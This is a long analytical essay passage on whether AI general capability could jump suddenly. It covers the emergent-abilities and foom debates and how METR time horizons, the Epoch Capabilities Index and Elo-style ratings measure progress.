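Researchers noticed sudden gains on particular tasks well before they had a theory of them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose in a similar way, but only at 68 billion parameters.

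Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Errors compound across the digits of an answer, as they do across the steps of a long task. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting a five-digit answer completely right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers will therefore show scores near zero and then a rapid rise, even though the model has been improving steadily.

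Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the improvement was smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, they found that the small models did slightly better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under just two kinds of scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

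Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They had found that models gave the right answers increasing probability even while their scores were flat, but this didn't explain why the scores rose when they did. Later work largely supports a position between the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of scoring explains some reported cases but not all. Some sharp changes remain on continuous measures, which give credit for small improvements. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found certain abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a particular level, whichever kind of measure they used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed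 abruptly at the same moment in training.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, explain how both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models, varying the random starting values at each size, and tested whether each model could add longer numbers than it had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden leap at whichever size the model happened to learn the method. The two groups remained distinct on a continuous measure, so the leap between individual models was real, but the size at which it appeared depended partly on chance.

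Developers usually train only one flagship model at a time, so the public sees only one of the results that chance could have produced. But a flagship model has many skills, and if luck in one skill has little to do with luck in another, the average across skills will still be smooth. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether luck in one skill is independent of luck in the others.

Most of the remaining evidence for sharp changes comes from small models or narrow tasks. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that the best evidence for an emergent ability is a new internal mechanism that explains it, and that the shape of a score curve is the wrong thing to look at. Researchers have yet to look for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. The jumps are also sudden relative to a model's size or training,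 and none of the studies measured how many years early they came.

One of Wei and colleagues' examples was not narrow, however. The test known as MMLU averages multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average. Those trained with at least 3 × 10²³ did far better. If the subjects had improved independently, an average of 57 of them should have risen gradually. (The gap between the two groups of models is about thirtyfold, so the rise may have been less abrupt than it looks.)

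The likely explanation is that a model cannot show what it knows about any of the test's 57 subjects until it can choose between lettered options. Zhao and colleagues attribute the leap mainly to this skill. In one experiment, they reset part of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU questions, some copies scored near zero, worse than random guessing, because they didn't give a valid answer. The other copies had learned the format, and a model three times as large learned it every time.

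A broad average can therefore jump when models meet a requirement that most of its parts share. On MMLU that requirement was trivial, and the jump probably exaggerated how much more the larger models knew. For general capability to jump, the shared requirement would have to matter as much outside the test as in it. Whether such a requirement exists depends on how much different intellectual skills have in common.

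## Is general intelligence one core method or a collection of many tools?

The best-known dispute about how much intellectual skills have in common began in November 2008, on a blog shared by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their name for a very fast rise in the abilities of a single AI system. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights would supply most of a general AI's power, so whoever found the last of them might pull far ahead within weeks. Hanson thought that capability comes from an enormous number of separate tools and facts, so no single discovery could improve everything.

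### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson then turned to Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that, besides a few key insights, tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

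Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the human brain. On this view, people differ from chimpanzees mostly in how their brains work, and people got from stone axes to nuclear reactors without any further redesign of the brain. Yudkowsky thought a mind as capable as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Yudkowsky also guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, of which perhaps one or two were really important. That guess did not quite mean that intelligence is simple, and Yudkowsky had earlier described it as the product of a complex set of principles.

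In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. "Lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, widens the lead. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow it, because they help the others catch up. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list, but the two disagreed about whether AI has a lumpy design.

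Hanson's case that it doesn't rests on how innovation usually works. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that people, companies and nations rely on a few very general tools and a great many specific ones, and that most of the value is in the specific ones. The value of tools roughly follows a power law. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a system has 1,000 tools and that the kth most valuable is worth 1/k as much as the best. Then:

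- Doubling the value of the best tool raises the total by about 13%.
- Doubling the value of the hundredth-best raises it by about 0.13%.
- The ten best tools together make up about 39% of the total.

If general intelligence depended on one core method, doubling that method's value would double the total value. In Hanson's view, even the luckiest discovery would raise the total by much less, and most discoveries do not involve the best tool.

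In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson also proposed using citation counts to check whether AI is an exception. If AI progress came in unusually large lumps, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. In most fields, the distribution of citations across papers has nearly the same shape once the counts are divided by the field's average. Hanson expected the same of recent AI research but gave no figures for it.

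The test has two weaknesses. Hanson later conceded that citations might reflect how a paper ranks within its field rather than how big an advance it made, in which case every field would have the same distribution. The more basic problem is that citations measure only research, which can progress smoothly even when its results arrive suddenly. As one reader of the post pointed out, many small improvements led up to the first nuclear bomb, but none added to the explosive yield until the bomb worked.

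### One system or many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) gives a different reason to doubt that one system will suddenly become good at everything. It describes general intelligence as a large collection of AI services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. One of these services develops new ones. If a customer needs something that no existing system can do, the development service builds a system that can.

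This picture depends on separating learning from competence, which are natural to think of together because a person uses the same brain for both. In AI, a developer can use vast resources to train a translation system and then sell a product that translates superbly but can't learn anything. Even a perfectly general learner would not be good at everything, because it would not have the time, information or computing power to learn everything.

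Drexler does not expect slow progress, since AI services could automate more and more of AI research. But the improvement would happen across many systems rather than inside one. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson notes that Drexler's argument is about lumps in tasks, whereas his own is about lumps in innovation. Either kind of lump can occur without the other, since one discovery might improve a thousand separate services at once, and a single all-purpose system might improve through a thousand small discoveries.

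Hanson quotes critics who expected larger systems to prevail. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a single system trained to do a whole task generally beats one that people assemble from parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Another critic pointed out that if many services need similar abilities, combining the services is more efficient.

So far the critics look right. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, says that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A tutor, a translator and a programming assistant can now all be the same model with different instructions. When a developer improves that model, all three services may improve at once. Their gains are therefore more closely related than Drexler's picture suggests, so averaging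 across them smooths out jumps less effectively.

The distinction between learning and competence has held up better. GPT-5, for example, learned a great deal in training but scored zero for storing new memories.

### From one core to a jump

Even if most intellectual skills do depend on one core method, it doesn't follow that general capability will jump. At least four other things have to be true:

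1. The core is simple. Hanson observes that if intelligence has ten pieces, each must be a big one, but if it has 100,000, people will presumably find them a few at a time.
2. Nobody has found it yet. If developers already have it, the jump from finding it is in the past.
3. It is valuable at once. An early version has to be much better than existing AI at many tasks. Korzekwa found that the first versions of major inventions are usually poor.
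4. Computing power doesn't hold it back. If the core works well only on computers much larger than any that exist, capability will rise as people build them.

The first two conditions give the following cases, with Hanson's view added for comparison:

| Kind of core | Expected shape of progress |
|---|---|
| Simple, not yet found | A large jump when somebody finds it, if the third and fourth conditions also hold |
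| Simple, already found | Progress follows computing power and data, so it is smooth unless spending leaps |
| Intricate, not yet found | Gradual progress as people find the parts, or a jump if nothing works until the last part is in place |
| Intricate, already found | Many small refinements |
| No core, only tools | Many small improvements and an occasional larger one |

AI Impacts lists three reasons why people suspect that intelligence is simple. It evolved fairly quickly. Some people find it conceivable that playing the board game Go takes nearly all the mental moves that a large class of intellectual work requires. And deep learning may already be the method and need only more hardware and some adjustment. The third reason supports the idea of a core but weakens the argument for a jump, because it puts us in the second row of the table.

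The group replies that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities are still rare. It would change its mind if someone showed both that intelligence is exceptionally simple, even for an invention, and that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities.

This is a reasonable demand, but the historical record offers little evidence on the second part. AI Impacts did not sort its cases by how simple the underlying idea was. Some of the largest leaps came from ideas that are easy to state, such as the nuclear chain reaction or the thin deck of the George Washington Bridge. But nobody has counted the equally simple ideas that caused no leap, so we don't know whether simplicity makes a leap more likely.

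### A core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the fullest recent case for the view in the first row of the table. Byrnes believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that large language models don't have it, and that a different kind of AI eventually will. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance disagree, and expect language models to continue on a smooth path to superintelligence.

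The evidence that general intelligence is one core method comes from the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which limits how complex they can be. And people invented farming, computers and rockets using the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex is a single learning algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this "one learning algorithm" hypothesis with evolved modularity, the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialised mechanisms and that learning mostly adjusts them.

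The genome is a generous limit because it holds about 750 megabytes of information, far more than the program that trains a language model. Only some of that information concerns the brain, but an algorithm small enough to fit in the genome could still take researchers a very long time to work out.

Byrnes also argues for the other conditions. Dozens of theories claim to explain the layers of the cortex, but none has produced a simulation that does anything like what the cortex does, so the core is still unknown. It would need very little computing power, and Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. A system built on it would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

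The reason for expecting such a short gap is that language models became useful early by imitating what people write, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to a game-playing program that learns from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person is hard, but getting it far beyond any person then takes little extra work. The new method would also have to compete with language models, so few people would notice it until it could do things those models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished.

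If this is right, general capability might jump for the same reason the record for crossing the Atlantic did. Planes improved for sixteen years before they could make the crossing at all. A new kind of AI could likewise improve for years without affecting any measure of the best available AI, and then overtake language models very quickly.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes admits that overlooked breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had at that point failed to solve for more than 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize, so a valuable result can stay out of reach for a long time. Byrnes expects language models to help in the search for the core, but only in the way that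 search engines and other research tools do.

The chain reaction is a better precedent than the suitcase, because it led to one of the largest leaps on record. The suitcase is a weak precedent because nobody was spending billions of dollars on luggage research.

The claim about 0 to 30 person-years is harder to accept. One critic replied to the essay that language models also have a simple core, which a thirty-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. Another asked why the method should need a lot of work before it looks impressive and hardly any afterwards. Byrnes answers that progress could be smooth only if something slowed the method down in between, and that it is hard to see what. But people often can't see such obstacles until they build the thing. In 1960, for example, it would have been hard to list everything telephone companies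 would need before they could use a laser.

### What the human departure from other apes suggests

Our own species is the main evidence that a small change in design can transform general ability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out Yudkowsky's version of the argument. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to people. The first increase changed little, but the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spaceships.

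In evolutionary terms this was quick. Chimpanzees and people are separated by about seven million years of intermediate steps, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. AI research was about 67 years old when Alexander wrote, so the same fraction of its history would be:

67 years × 7 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.9 years

Alexander calls this comparison very forced, and there is no reason why the two histories should run at proportional speeds.

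Paul Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the things people turned out to be good at. A chimpanzee gains little from an aptitude for science or technology, so evolution may have passed over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to overlook such an easy improvement.

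AI Impacts similarly argues that it is unclear whether humans were much better than earlier hominids at short-term survival and reproduction, which is what evolution selects for. Someone trying to breed human-like abilities could probably have produced a somewhat worse version first, with a chimpanzee-sized brain. The group also considers whether AI might leap simply by using more hardware, the equivalent of a bigger brain. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would presumably already be using a lot of it, so a leap would require a new reason to use more, such as the discovery of a core method of general intelligence.

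Yudkowsky answers that generality itself is the important point. Human brains evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people, but they could also design a nuclear power station. He grants that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming at generality, but doubts that they will first get an AI with nearly the depth of human intelligence, most of its breadth, and only a tenth of its practical effect.

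Hanson accepts that something important happened but explains it differently. He argues that a person raised without any culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. People became able to accumulate knowledge when modest improvements in watching others, copying their movements and making distinct sounds together passed a threshold. Hanson says that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that evidence of an important difference would be a reason to reconsider.

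If Hanson is right about the ape comparison, AI has already gone through part of the same transition, because language models learn from the knowledge that people have accumulated. AI systems may yet start to build on their own discoveries and pass them on to one another, which could speed up progress a great deal without any new core method.

The ape comparison shows that a fairly small change to a brain can have huge consequences, but it is poor evidence about how often that happens when somebody is deliberately looking for such changes. Christiano's reply persuaded Alexander not to give the comparison much weight, and that seems right.

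### AlphaGo Zero and the several games of AlphaZero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. Within days it passed the best human players. Yudkowsky saw this as strong evidence against Hanson's view, because a program with the right design had done better without any of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. In most accounts of foom, AI improves its own design, but AlphaGo Zero hadn't needed to.

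Hanson replied that computer scientists had found many simple tools that beat people at a range of tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and saw little reason to think it was the last one anybody would need. He also compared it to a large earthquake. If you already expect an occasional big one, seeing one shouldn't change your estimates much, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview with AI Impacts, he conceded that the original AlphaGo program was a lump, but thought it was no lumpier than other advances in computing over the previous 70 years.

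Yudkowsky complained that it was hard to tell what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending." The challenge was fair, because a theory that allows for occasional large advances is consistent with any single one. Hanson proposed the citation test partly in response.

DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, which some people have called a discontinuity in playing several games. AI Impacts reasoned that if AlphaZero was the only such case among many areas of AI progress, it should hardly make other discontinuities seem more likely. But if AlphaZero was a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already worked to improve, AI Impacts would think discontinuities around AGI more likely. It would also be more inclined to trust the widespread expectation of a jump, even without a good explicit argument for one.

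Drexler distinguishes general learning from general competence. AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but each trained copy played only one of them. So it advanced general learning more than general competence, and it would not have raised a measure of how many things a single trained system can do.

Go is also unusually easy for a program to learn by itself, because both players can see the whole board, the rules are exact, and the program can play millions of games against itself and find out who won. Real work rarely has these features. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents are doing, began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero showed that a good method can replace human knowledge in a narrow setting, but it was weak evidence about wider ones.

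### Language models gave each side something

Language models are a better test, because they are much more general. Their basic design, called the transformer, is simple, and the same design can handle law, poetry and programming without a separate module for each. This looks like a core method. But a transformer can do none of these things until developers have trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, which is what Hanson would call content, and used a great deal of computing power to do so. (The common factor in models' test scores doesn't settle the matter, since developers could also produce it by working on every skill separately.)

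In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander lists the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models:

- neural networks, in the 1950s
- networks with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning, in 2010
- the transformer, in 2017
- training on human feedback, in 2022
- models that reason step by step before answering, in 2024

Six landmarks in about seventy years is close to the number Yudkowsky had in mind. But any list of landmarks is short because it leaves out smaller advances. To choose between Yudkowsky and Hanson, we need to know how much of the progress came from the landmarks.

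Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure something like this. An earlier estimate was that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to see how much difference each one made. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. From other research, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. That makes less than 100-fold in total, which leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain.

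Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gap to innovations that become more valuable as models use more computing power. Experiments on small models would largely miss these gains. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one on a small computer, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. After six such increases, the new design is 128 times as efficient, even though nobody has had a new idea in the meantime. The transformer is a likely example. Byrnes cites a well-known comparison from 2020, in which transformers and an older design called the LSTM improved at different rates as they grew larger.

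This finding supports Yudkowsky on the number of ideas, since a few innovations account for most of the gains and the many small ones for rather little. But it supports Hanson on the lack of a jump, because the benefits of those few ideas arrived over years, as developers built larger computers. In terms of the four conditions, computing power kept even a very important idea from having its full effect at once.

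This may or may not continue. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that such innovations could support arguments for or against an explosion driven by AI improving its own software, depending on other assumptions. If somebody finds an innovation of this kind when huge data centres already exist, its advantage at large scale would be available immediately, and the result could be much more sudden.

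*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better training data. If so, that would support Hanson's view, but the post relies on its author's experience and offers no detailed evidence.

Byrnes doubts that language models are a guide to what comes next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. People often take such figures as a sign that AI normally advances through a long series of improvements. In a note added to the earlier essay in July 2026, Byrnes calls this somewhat misleading, and says that to the extent that it is true, it reflects language models' reliance on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not share. This could be correct, but it also means that smooth progress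 in language models would not count against Byrnes's prediction, which only attempts to build a brain-like AI could test.

### Who was right?

In 2023 one reader reviewed the roughly 700 pages of debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson and scored the predictions that later events had tested. For each prediction, the reader asked whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened.

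| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a simulated copy of a human brain | AI | The copy, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Whether AI systems can easily share what they have learned | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Whether an improvement to one system helps others | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
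| Importance of computing power | Much less than algorithms | High | Hanson |
| Importance of human knowledge | Low, with the right design | High | Unclear |
| Number of insights needed | About ten at most | A great many | Unclear |

The reader judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall. Many of those who commented disagreed, and some thought that Yudkowsky had clearly won.

It isn't clear what Hanson predicted. His emphasis on content looks prescient if content means the text that language models learn from. But he praised Cyc because its builders were coding knowledge by hand, and some readers concluded that his view implied deep learning shouldn't work at all. Yudkowsky's record is also unclear. He later claimed to have argued in the debate that simple designs would generalise widely, on the grounds that people have a visual cortex but no special cortex for designing cars. A reader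 who searched the text of the debate couldn't find this argument.

People also disagree about what has happened since. Developers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, which seems to support Hanson on sharing, but this generally works only if the models began as copies of the same one. Developers still usually train new models from scratch. On computing power, one commenter thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would have helped AI progress more than sending modern chips.

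The scoring left out one of Hanson's least successful forecasts. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which already looks far too long. He reached this figure partly by assuming that progress would not be lumpy. But many small improvements can add up quickly if enough people are making them, so a bad forecast of the date does not show that AI advances in large lumps.

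The prediction about the number of insights matters most for jumps, and it is the hardest to score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. One commenter replied that the main difference was more computing power, and predicted that developers would soon match GPT-4 with a very simple program that needed at most two new ideas. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people don't agree on what counts as one insight. The transformer could count as one because a single paper introduced it, but its inventors combined several ideas that other researchers had already had.

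## How can a jump be measured when general capability has no natural unit?

People who argue about whether general capability will jump assume that the jump can be measured. A jump in the height of structures is easy to measure, because the difference between 100 and 110 metres is the same as the difference between 300 and 310, even if the second ten metres are much harder to build. Height is measured on an interval scale, which is a scale where equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured.

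AI Impacts' formula for how many years early an advance came divides the latest gain by the usual gain per year, so it works only on an interval scale. If the trend is linear, the scale doesn't need a meaningful zero, and a record of temperatures would give the same answer in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. An exponential trend needs a true zero as well, because percentage growth means nothing without one. (20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.)

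A test score is different. Suppose the best AI system's score on a hundred-question test rises as shown in the second column below. The third column replaces each score with another number but keeps the order.

| January | Questions right | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1 |
| 2024 | 20 | 2 |
| 2025 | 30 | 3 |
| 2026 | 60 | 4 |

The 2026 system is (60 − 30) ÷ 10 − 1 = 2 years early if we count the questions it got right, but (4 − 3) ÷ 1 − 1 = 0 years early if we use the relabelled scores. Nobody would accept such a relabelling of metres, but the number of questions a system gets right depends on which questions the designers happened to write. If they wrote thirty that a system can answer once it gets slightly better, its score will jump by 30 when it does.

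The fullest account of this problem is an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, who argues that existing measures of AI can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. To measure a jump, a score must be proportional to what the test measures, and that must be proportional to what people care about. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Speed also helps in football, but it isn't proportional to how good a player is. The great midfielder Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as other players. A pupil who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

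Temperature once had no natural unit either. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in the same pattern as they warm, so thermometers using them disagreed about which temperature differences were equal. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that settled the question, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, too close to tell them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many tests into a single scale with a wider range, which Epoch AI uses for its public index.

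The equation is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

- **C** is the model's capability, the number that the index reports.
- **D** is the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- **α** is the test's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A high α means that a small improvement in the model raises its score a lot.
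- **σ** is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

If α is 1, a model one unit above the test's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. One unit below gives 27%, and two units below gives 12%.

Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard test, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, the third model is two units above the easy test and two units below the hard one. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, although they have never taken the same test.

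The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The paper therefore fixes one test's difficulty at 0 and its discrimination at 1, which puts GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. An arbitrary zero and unit are harmless here, as they are in Celsius.

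The choice of σ is a more serious problem. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% is the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would be about one and a half times the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, and Lewis points out that it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. Both explain between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. So the distances between models depend partly on the curve the researchers assumed, and the data can't show which curve is right.

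Lewis accepts that swapping one reasonable curve for another would hardly affect the overall picture. The more important assumption is that the curve has the same shape for every test, apart from being shifted and stretched. It is hard to see why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general capability in exactly the same way. If the shape can differ from test to test, the data determine only the order of the models.

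This matters because the tests change as models improve. If newer tests are more sensitive to differences between models, the same rise in score represents a smaller improvement. The equation allows for this through α, but it can separate the effect of better models from that of more sensitive tests only if the assumed shape is correct.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the distance between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was about half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that a series of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Lewis argues that the distances are artefacts of the statistical model, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

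Epoch AI defends the scale as linear. It says a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in the index. But impressiveness is a human judgement, and human judgement did not match the scale in the comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues offer a better defence of the index. They admit it is unclear what a score of 3 means, and that no single number fully describes a model. But the index predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon well, explaining 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual tests. This is good evidence that the index measures something real, but not that the intervals between scores are right, because both measures could be distorted in the same way.

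The researchers also checked whether the method could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. In simulations it usually detected it within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Because the researchers chose the "true" capability numbers themselves, the simulations could not test whether real capability has such numbers.

### METR's time horizon

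METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted a measure with more familiar units. David Rein, one of its researchers, told Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the work began from a wish for a single vertical axis on which to plot years of progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, chose the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The method has three steps:

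1. **Time people on the tasks.** The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a small program). The longest take many hours. If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If it has no usable times, somebody estimates the length.
2. **Run the AI model on the same tasks.** It attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
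3. **Fit a curve.** METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

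This equation is nearly the same as the index's, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. It improves on the index because difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the fit itself. Minutes also have a true zero, and every minute is the same length.

But an extra hour of task length may not always mean the same gain in capability. Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Someone with ordinary school maths might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student could answer quickly, but we would not call the student hundreds of times as capable. Task length also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing the same problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

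If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a task takes, steady improvement in ability will produce exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis finds this pattern in METR's results, where the horizon roughly doubles with every additional 6 percentage points of tasks completed. A model that improves from 50% to 62% has therefore about quadrupled its horizon. The same results look steady when graphed as scores and explosive when graphed as horizons.

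Lewis doesn't think METR built this relationship in by definition, because METR timed the tasks independently. Someone could also take the exponential at face value and conclude that our intuitions about ability are logarithmic, as our sense of loudness roughly is. The measurements fit either view.

METR's main defence of the time horizon, given in *Time horizon limitations* (2026), is that the important result is the long-run rate of growth rather than any one model's figure. It makes little difference to that rate whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds when later models' horizons are thousands of times longer. METR also warns in the note that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line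 or a hyperbola.

These are good reasons to use the horizon for forecasting when AI will manage month-long software tasks. That forecast requires only that the trend continues. It doesn't require equal ratios of task length to be equal steps in capability, and METR doesn't claim that they are. Lewis therefore disagrees mostly with people who treat the graph as a measure of AI capability in general.

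### Ratings from contests

Chess players have ratings with a clear meaning. In the Elo system:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. (A draw counts as half a win.) So equal differences in rating mean equal differences in the odds of winning, measured on a logarithmic scale. Users can rate AI models in the same way by choosing between two models' answers.

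Ratings work in chess because being good at chess is almost the same thing as beating people at chess, but most work isn't a contest. If one model beats another at programming 99.9% of the time, the odds are about a thousand to one, but it doesn't follow that the winner is a thousand times as good a programmer. The win rate also depends on how reliably the contest picks out the better competitor. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. Alice's rating would be far above Bob's in the first case and close to it in the second.

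Ratings also show how a straight line and an exponential can describe the same progress. If a player gains 100 points a year, the rating rises in a straight line, while the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. A reader of Lewis's essay made this point about the Epoch index and METR's horizon, taking them to be one quantity in different units. Epoch AI's figures from the index's launch suggest something similar, since a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

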